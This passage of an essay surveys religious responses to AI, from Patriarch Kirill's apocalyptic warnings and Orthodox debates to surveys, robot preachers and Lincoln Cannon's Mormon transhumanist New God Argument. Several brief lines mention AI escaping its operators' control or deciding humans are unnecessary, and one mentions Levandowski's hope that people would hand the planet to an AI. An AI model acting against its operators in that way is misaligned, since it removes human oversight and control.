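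By the end of 2025 he had brought the two themes closer together, warning that people who prefer talking to machines may lose their sense of good and evil and that this could hasten the "era of antichrist", as OrthoChristian's *Orthodox Attitude Toward AI* recounts.

His speech of 26 November 2026 was the darkest so far. He told the World Russian People's Council, a nationalist forum, that scientists had serious grounds to fear losing control of AI, which might decide that people were an unnecessary link in the production chain. Vesti, a Russian state news site, quoted him as adding that the fulfilment of the prophecy of the Apocalypse seemed closer than ever, and this time he attached no condition to the claim. But he then told Orthodox Christians not to despair, because God would task them with taming this new force, according to a summary in Meduza's *Russian Orthodox Patriarch Kirill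 says God will task Christians with taming AI* (2026).

Kirill believes that AI has already overtaken humans in many respects and that they keep an advantage only in will and morality. The newspaper Kommersant quoted him as saying that people can control AI only if they preserve both, and that only faith in God gives them a chance of doing so. Stronger character would help if the danger is that people hand over their decisions because thinking is tiresome. It would do little against a system that pursues its own course against its operators' wishes, since a devout engineer has no more access to its inner workings than an atheist does. Kirill has also called for strict state control of AI, so he at least acknowledges that faith alone is not enough. Conscientious unbelievers also have good reason to dispute his premise that only faith can sustain morality.

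Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Patriarch Kirill dismisses nuclear fears* (2024) reported that Kirill, addressing the same council in November 2024, dismissed fears of nuclear war as a tactic of Russia's enemies and said that Christians do not fear the end of the world because they are waiting for Christ. A believer can consistently welcome Christ's return and oppose whatever might bring on a reign of evil first. But it is also hard to explain why the end of the world should be a reason for calm about Russian missiles and for urgency about AI. One explanation is that a warning about the end of the world fits a political programme. In the 2026 speech, Kirill gave Russia a special mission because, he said, its people combine advanced science with deep faith. Alongside the speech, Meduza printed a demand by President Putin that Russia monitor its own AI models to keep out foreign values.

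### Orthodox disagreement, and a position still to come

Kirill's speeches do not settle doctrine, and other officials of his church sound quite different. Vladimir Legoida, who heads its department for relations with society and the media, told an economic forum in 2025 that AI is a value-neutral tool that can be good or bad depending on how people use it. He did not consider it a global problem for the Church. The late Archpriest Dimitry Smirnov compared AI to a knife. Legoida's view is compatible with the Baptists' 2019 sentence about the use of AI, but not with their 2026 sentence about the tools.

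Fyodor Lukyanov, a priest who chairs the patriarch's commission on the family, wants a law against transferring the human image to machines. He also proposes labels on AI-made content and limits on children's early access to AI. OrthoChristian presents his approach and Legoida's as complementary, but the two disagree on a basic point. A ban on machines with a human likeness makes sense only if a design can do harm before anyone misuses it. For a Christian who thinks the human face reflects God, a machine with a human face is already a kind of counterfeit. There is also a secular case for the ban, since a face and a voice encourage users to trust a product and grow attached to it. But the law would be hard to draft. It might cover a cartoon assistant or a medical training dummy and miss a faceless text chatbot that talks like a devoted friend.

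The Russian Orthodox Church had no single document on AI in December 2025, and still had none on 22 October 2026. That day its governing Synod instructed its bioethics commission to work out a position and added "high technologies" to the commission's name, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. The commission must submit its results to the church leadership. A document on gene therapy shows how such a text can gain authority. The Synod adopted it in July 2026 and provided for the Bishops' Council to review it, according to OrthoChristian's *Russian Synod adopts document on gene therapy and genetic diagnostics* (2026). Kirill's November speech, given five weeks after the commission received its instructions on AI, has not gone through a similar process.

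Alarm extends beyond Moscow. Ilia II, patriarch of the Georgian Orthodox Church, warned a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2025 that AI could drive the world into an abyss of unprecedented sins, according to SPZh's *Georgian Patriarch* (2025). Orthodox scholars can be calmer. Panagiotopoulos, in *Artificial intelligence as a challenge for Christian Orthodox Ethos*, also warns against idolising machines, but he recommends vigilance, self-restraint and *diakrisis*, the discernment that monks cultivate to tell good impulses from bad ones. His advice is for people who expect to live with AI rather than for those who expect the world to end soon.

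### What people in the pews think

Leaders' statements are weak evidence of what members believe. Lifeway Research found in 2026 that 61% of US Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, while 28% disagreed and 11% were not sure. The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026) reported that 10% of pastors used AI regularly, 32% were experimenting with it, 18% were waiting for better examples of how it could help them, 20% were ignoring it and 18% were deliberately avoiding it.

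The 61% are worried about Christianity, a much narrower concern than human survival. Someone could fear sloppy AI sermons and dismiss the talk of catastrophe, or the reverse. Still, the figure suggests that the Brentwood drafters judged their audience correctly when they wrote that many Christians feel overwhelmed and fearful.

Data on churchgoers alone cannot show that believers worry more than other people. Americans in general are wary too. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Half were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew also found that 73% thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Only about a third of US adults attend religious services at least monthly, so many people who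 rarely attend must share that objection.

The Lifeway and Pew percentages do not show whether religion itself makes people wary of AI. To find out, a pollster would need to ask believers and unbelievers the same question and then compare people of similar age, education and politics. American churchgoers are older than average, and older Americans tend to be more worried about AI, so a gap between believers and unbelievers might have little to do with religion.

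Pew compared people by religious commitment in 2016, when it asked more than 4,700 US adults about gene editing, synthetic blood and brain implants for healthy people. At least six in ten of the most religious said that each would be meddling with nature and would cross a line. Most of the least religious saw such enhancements as one more way for humans to better themselves. The difference is large, but the survey is a decade old and asked about changes to the human body, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of attitudes to chatbots.

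By contrast, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright, in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), found in eight experiments with 2,462 people that those prompted to think about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations. They suggest that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so a human adviser seems less superior. Researchers have often failed to replicate experiments that prompt people with religious ideas, so this result needs caution. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more religious people are more suspicious of machines.

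### AI in the confessional and the pulpit

Churches have had to decide about ordinary uses of AI while the larger arguments continue. In a guide covering a dozen cases, the ERLC approves of AI for much office work, and for live translation when a church has new neighbours who speak another language, provided that a native speaker checks written material. It strongly discourages counselling by chatbot because a suffering person needs the support of other people. The maker of LOGOS, an AI assistant trained on Orthodox teaching, similarly said it was meant to offer reliable answers and never to replace spiritual guidance, according to Eurasia Review.

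A Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, tested that line in autumn 2024. Staff at St Peter's Chapel and a local university put a computer in the confessional, where visitors could talk to an animated Jesus on a screen. It did not offer the sacrament of confession, and the organisers warned people not to disclose personal information. More than 1,000 people used it over two months. Of the roughly 230 who gave feedback, about two-thirds called it a spiritual experience, the Guardian reported in *Deus in machina* (2024). That is more enthusiasm than the surveys would suggest. But the visitors had chosen to try it, most left no feedback, and nobody compared their reactions with those of people who talked to a priest.

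Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues compared robot and human preachers in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023). They first surveyed 398 visitors to Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, who had heard a sermon from either a human priest or a robot called Mindar. Those who had heard the robot found their preacher less credible and donated less. The researchers had not chosen who heard which preacher, so the robot may have attracted less devout visitors. To rule this out, they randomly assigned 239 people at a Taoist temple in Singapore to hear the same sermon from a priest or from Pepper, a small humanoid robot. Those who heard Pepper again found their preacher less credible and donated less, and they were less willing to pass on the message.

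Neither robot could hold the sort of conversation that chatbots now manage easily, but the third experiment gives some reason to doubt that better machines would close the gap. The researchers asked 274 American Christians to read a sermon online, telling half that a preacher had written it and half that an AI had. The readers who believed it came from an AI found it less credible, largely because they thought an AI was less able to think and feel. Better writing would not remove that objection, because people would still have to believe that the machine meant what it preached.

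## The Mormon and Christian transhumanist case for hope

A few believers hope for far more from AI than live translation or help with a sermon. Lincoln Cannon, an American software engineer with a degree in philosophy, co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006 and was its president until 2016. He is also a founder and board member of the Christian Transhumanist Association, whose members come from other churches.

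Neither the Mormon nor the Christian transhumanist group speaks for a church, and the Mormon one is tiny compared with the 17 million Latter-day Saints. Gregory Smith's *What is Mormon Transhumanism?*, a review of Cannon's ideas for a Latter-day Saint journal, put the Mormon group's membership in the late 2010s at 591, of whom 376 had made their names public. Smith, a Canadian physician, had assumed nobody would think transhumanism and Mormon belief were compatible, but he conceded that "at least a few individuals" did.

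### Becoming like God

Most Christian teaching holds that God made everything from nothing and differs in kind from human beings, who remain creatures even when they come to share in his life. Latter-day Saints believe that God has a body, that he organised matter that had always existed, and that human beings are his children and can grow up to be like him, which they call exaltation. Lorenzo Snow, a 19th-century president of the church, put the idea in a couplet: as man now is, God once was, and as God now is, man may be.

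If God works on existing matter, then his children may be able to learn to heal the sick, raise the dead and form a world. Technology then looks like part of their education. Cannon (2024) argues in *The Church on Artificial Intelligence* that people should count AI among the means of exaltation if it can help them grow and learn.

The church itself teaches that exaltation comes through Christ's atonement and through rites such as baptism and temple marriage. It is also cautious about the first half of Snow's couplet, on which Cannon's best-known argument depends. Its 2014 essay *Becoming Like God* says that little has been revealed about whether God was once a man, and that the church therefore teaches little about it.

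### The New God Argument

Cannon and Joseph West first formulated the New God Argument in 2008. The latest wording is that of Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*. He does not offer it as a proof that God exists. He wants to show that anyone who trusts humanity to become superhuman should also trust in something that may qualify as God. The steps, under his names for them, are these:

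- Courage Assumption: humanity probably will not die out before it becomes a superhuman civilisation.
- Alignment Argument: at least one of three things is true. Humanity will probably die out first, or it will probably survive and gather power in one centre (a "singleton"), or superhuman civilisations would probably be more compassionate than people are now.
- Decentralization Assumption: a superhuman humanity will probably spread power out.
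- Compassion Conclusion: by elimination, superhuman civilisations would probably be more compassionate than we are.
- Generalized Simulation Argument: again, at least one of three things is true. Humanity will probably die out first, or it will probably not make many worlds that repeat its own evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilisation probably made our world.
- Fecundity Assumption: a superhuman humanity will probably make many such worlds.
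- Creation Conclusion: by elimination, a superhuman civilisation probably made ours.

The God Conclusion joins the two results.

The creation step adapts an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Suppose one civilisation arises unaided, becomes superhuman and makes 1,000 worlds like its own past. Of the 1,001 worlds that now exist, 1,000 were made. The inhabitants all see much the same history, so they cannot tell which kind of world they live in. With no other evidence, each should think it about 99.9% likely that somebody made their world.

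The result barely depends on the figure of 1,000, since 100 worlds would still give 99%. It depends much more on how many civilisations reach the stage of making worlds. If only one unaided civilisation in 10,000 reached it and made 1,000 worlds, there would be 1,000 made worlds beside 10,000 unaided ones. The chance of living in a made world would then fall to about 9%, ignoring any worlds created from within made worlds.

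### Testing the premises

Cannon defends the Courage Assumption on practical and moral grounds. Nobody knows it to be false, and people who trust in it may help make it true. That is a sensible attitude to the future, but it cannot support a conclusion about the past, such as whether our world had a creator. Cannon's argument therefore works best against secular transhumanists who already expect humanity to survive and run simulations full of conscious people. They have less reason to dismiss a creator than they may think. Anyone who shares Pope Leo's view that computers experience nothing can reply that a conscious person cannot be living in a computed world, though Cannon's wording allows for other ways of making a world.

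In *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, Wójtowicz (2025) examined the logic of a 2022 version of the argument. He found that its eliminations work only if "probably" means a chance above 50%, and he cited a survey in which people took the word to mean anything from 45% to 85%. Cannon can adopt the 50% threshold, but the word causes a bigger problem in the conclusion, which combines two probable claims. If there is a 60% chance that a superhuman civilisation would be compassionate and an independent 60% chance that one made our world, the chance of a compassionate creator is only 36%.

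The compassion step has a larger gap. Cannon argues that when many people hold enormous power, any of them could ruin the rest, so a civilisation lasts only if its members cooperate to a degree "practically indistinguishable from compassion". That is plausible among equals, although fear can also produce cooperation, as it has between nuclear powers. But such cooperation doesn't protect the weak. People who cooperate closely with one another still keep hens in cages. Wójtowicz asks whom superhumans would feel compassion for, a question that matters most to the inhabitants of a made world because they could never threaten their makers.

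Cannon comes closest to giving the makers a motive for kindness in an older version of the step, which he now treats as a special case of the current one. A civilisation that makes many worlds has reason to suspect that somebody made its own, so it would probably treat its creations at least as well as it expects its own makers to treat it. This form of the golden rule is a weak guarantee, because a civilisation that expected little kindness from its makers would owe little to its creations.

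Suffering is a further problem, since a world that repeats evolutionary history contains hundreds of millions of years of predation and disease. Latter-day Saints commonly answer that people need "opposition in all things" (2 Nephi 2:11) and life in a body if they are to learn to choose well and become like God. That may explain some hardship, but it does not explain why an infant dies before choosing anything. Latter-day Saints can add that God did not create matter or its laws and so cannot do everything, but this defense would not cover engineers who wrote the laws of a simulated world. Cannon's wording softens the problem, since beings "more compassionate than we are" could still be far from perfect, but most believers think they are trusting in someone better than that.

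Suffering also creates a tension between the two halves of the argument. The more compassionate a superhuman civilisation is, the less likely it seems to rerun a history that includes smallpox and the slave trade, so a stronger case for compassion weakens the case for the Fecundity Assumption. Cannon needs makers who care about their creatures and still judge such a world worth having. Parents make a similar judgement when they have a child who is bound to suffer, but unlike these makers, they do not design the diseases that cause the suffering.

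Wójtowicz also accuses Cannon of contradicting himself by saying both that humanity comes from superhumanity and that superhumanity comes from humanity. This objection fails because humanity could come from one superhumanity and become another, just as a woman can have a mother and become one. But the chain of creators doesn't explain why there is a world at all, whether it began with a civilisation that nobody made or had no beginning. Latter-day Saints can accept that because they believe matter has always existed, while Catholics and Baptists believe God is the explanation.

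### AI as a child

In *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon extends the pattern to machines. He writes that humanity is to AI as God is to humanity, which makes AI our "spirit children". He denies that AI is a god. In Latter-day Saint scripture, an intelligence can gain moral agency, the power to choose between good and evil, and Cannon thinks AI may do so too if people help. He warns that if people oppress AI as a slave, it will increasingly embody their cruelty. Rabbi Navon would have people treat a machine as a person once there is reasonable doubt about whether it has a mind, but Cannon thinks people have duties to it earlier, when it has only the potential for one.

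In 2026 he defended this outlook against Levi Checketts, a theologian who has written a Catholic response to transhumanism and a book on AI and poverty. According to summaries on the Mormon Transhumanist Association's website, Cannon first supported advancing AI to raise humanity toward superhumanity, and used the Latter-day Saint form of theosis to challenge other theologians' accounts of dignity. Checketts criticised him, and Cannon replied that Checketts had mischaracterised his views but that the two agreed on some points about superhumanity and the Logos, the divine Word that John's Gospel identifies with Christ.

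The Catholic objection to measuring people by performance would apply to Cannon if he based dignity on what people may become. He can answer that every person is already a child of God. That is a good answer, but it means enhancement adds nothing to anyone's dignity.

### Hopeful people who are worried

The Christian Transhumanist Association's reply to Leo's encyclical, *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, is friendlier and more anxious than the word "transhumanist" might suggest. It warns that AI could damage livelihoods, erode culture and evolve beyond human control, and calls its development "increasingly reckless". It also defends the aim of becoming "more than human" through faith, hope and love, in cooperation with the Holy Spirit. It complains that Christian humanism, which it traces to the Renaissance, may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age.

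Leo also uses "more than human" to describe what grace does to people, so the phrase alone does not show that he and the association disagree. The reply also does not name an enhancement that its author would accept and Leo would refuse. A reader asked in the comments why the association did not say "more fully human", since "more than human" could suggest that God's creation of humans was not enough. The question is fair, and to answer it the association would have to say which technologies it has in mind.

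Some people in the Mormon association's circle are more alarmed. Evan Hadfield told its 2024 conference that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human flourishing through loss of control and concentration of power. He also suggested that corporations have been a form of AI since 1844. Another writer on the association's website asks whether an empathetic superintelligence could govern for everyone, but judges centralised power too risky. In his own argument, Cannon treats a singleton as one way humanity could fail.

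Like Leo and the Grand Imam of Al-Azhar, the transhumanists fear a few people holding power over AI. But spreading that power out is also dangerous. If an AI system could help its user make a deadly virus, a million users would be more dangerous than ten. Cannon's remedy is greater compassion, which he has argued a decentralised civilisation would need in order to last. His argument doesn't show that such a civilisation would become compassionate enough in time.

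### What the Latter-day Saint church teaches

Leaders of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints have been much more practical. On 13 March 2024, Gerrit Gong, one of the church's twelve apostles, and John Pingree, another senior leader, presented employees worldwide with principles for the church's use of AI (The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, 2024). Under these principles, AI should support people's connection with God and never replace it. The church will disclose when people are dealing with AI, protect sacred and personal information, and check AI's output for truthfulness. According to Cannon's summary, Gong warned against both unwarranted enthusiasm and undue alarm.

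The published *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence* credit AI with "significant potential" to assist God's work of "salvation and exaltation", which sounds close to Cannon's view. The examples are more modest: family history research, translation and office processes. These help the church reach people, but using them does not make anyone a god. When Gong spoke of bringing body and spirit together "in new ways", Cannon took it as a hint that people who develop AI are repeating God's creation of spirit children. The remark does not require that reading, and Gong has since called AI a tool and said that it "cannot create God".

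In November 2025, Gong said the church was setting boundaries on AI images of deity and on the use of AI to prepare talks, Deseret News (2025) reported. In December, the church added a handbook section telling members that AI cannot replace divine inspiration "or the individual work required to receive it", according to Church News' *Update to General Handbook includes guidance on use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

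The church's best reply to Cannon comes from the phrase about individual work. In January 2024 another apostle, David Bednar, told students that AI could "diminish and suffocate" their moral agency. If people become like God by making choices and doing hard things, a machine that chooses and works for them takes away their means of growth. Bednar and Cannon start from the same doctrine, but Cannon expects AI to extend what people can do, while Bednar fears that people will stop choosing and working for themselves. Each could be right about different users, so the doctrine alone does not settle whether to be hopeful.

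Many members are less cautious than Bednar. Researchers at BYU-Idaho and the University of Southern California surveyed 1,797 American Latter-day Saints in 2025 and 2026, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS leaders have warned against treating A.I. like God. Are members listening?* (2026). In a year, the share who thought it appropriate to ask AI for advice on a personal ethical dilemma rose from about a quarter to 42%, and the share willing to discuss their personal worthiness with a chatbot rose from 17% to 29%. About a third had brought AI fully into their religious lives, and nearly 60% of this group called themselves very active in the church, compared with 40% of those who avoided AI altogether. The figures are rough because the researchers relied on a polling firm's panels and on students who passed the questionnaire along. They also describe people who consult chatbots, and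 very few of these people may be transhumanists.

### Apocalypse in secular form

Secular hopes for AI can look religious too. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with the writers of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both groups feel out of place in the present world and expect a new one where people will live in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, those bodies are machines or simulations. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, goes further and calls transhumanism a secular survival of Christian ideology. There is some direct descent, since Wójtowicz counts the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin among the movement's progenitors. Predictions that AI will kill everyone follow a similar pattern but end in damnation instead of heaven.

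None of this makes the predictions false. Johannes Kepler put the sun at the centre of the planets partly because he thought it was an image of God the Father, and the planets do orbit it. A belief's origin counts against it when people would hold the belief whatever the evidence was. Forecasts about AI vary a lot in this respect. Anyone can investigate whether AI agents have escaped their operators' control, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would worry an engineer raised without religion. There is far less evidence that superintelligence will abolish both death and injustice, so that forecast's resemblance to an old religious promise is a reason to ask whether people believe it because they need to.

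Religious transhumanists openly say that their hope comes from scripture, and they may see the secular version of that hope as confirmation of it. But if the secular version was copied from the religious one, it adds no support, just as a newspaper adds none to a story by reprinting it from another paper.

### False messiahs

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Judaism at Arizona State University, objects to the transhumanist hope and has called transhumanism a "false messianism". Ted Peters's *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* (2026) includes her case. She describes the movement as a programme for the planned obsolescence of humanity, with AI as its main achievement. She wants strict regulation and taxes on technology companies to repair the damage. She also wants people to stop venerating the companies' owners, who she says "are not gods" and will die like everyone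 else.

Arvin Gouw, a theologian and medical researcher, replies that she treats several different things as the same. AI that helps to diagnose cancer replaces nobody, and a device that restores movement to a paralysed person is a treatment. He adds that she criticises transhumanists for thinking progress inevitable while presenting destruction as almost equally inevitable. He is right on both points, and most people who build or buy AI do so for reasons unrelated to a posthuman future. But he accepts her main religious claim, that enhancement can become an attempt at self-salvation and that technical progress is not moral progress.

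In Peters's *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer* (2026), Calvin Mercer, a scholar of religion who gives posthumans a qualified welcome, accepts that extreme transhumanists risk making technology an idol. But he thinks the charge of pride also applies to people who are too attached to their own species, and he sees something of Babel in the assumption that only beings in human form could matter to God.

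The clearest test of the idolatry charge is Way of the Future, a church founded by Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber. He filed the church's papers in 2015, and Wired magazine made them widely known in 2017. Its stated purpose was to develop, promote and worship a "Godhead" based on AI. Levandowski argued that people would have no better word than "god" for something a billion times cleverer than they are, and he hoped they would hand over the planet to it peacefully. He closed the church in 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. In 2023 he told Bloomberg that he was reviving it.

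Levandowski did what the critics describe. In Isaiah 44, a man burns half a log to cook his dinner, carves the other half into a god and asks it to save him. Levandowski likewise proposed to worship something that people would make. He wanted to worship it because it would be intelligent, but intelligence is no reason to think it would be good. His church shows that someone can hold this view, but it had no building and held no regular services, so it is little evidence that many people do.

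The same charge fits the two associations less well. Cannon places AI below humanity and warns against worshipping it, and the Christian association looks to Christ and the Holy Spirit. A traditional theologian could still object to the God in Cannon's argument, who belongs to an advanced civilisation that evolved as we did. A Catholic would say that worshipping such a being, however kind and powerful, is worshipping a creature. Latter-day Saints have heard that objection from other Christians for nearly two centuries. Their answer depends on what they think God is, and advances in AI won't change that.
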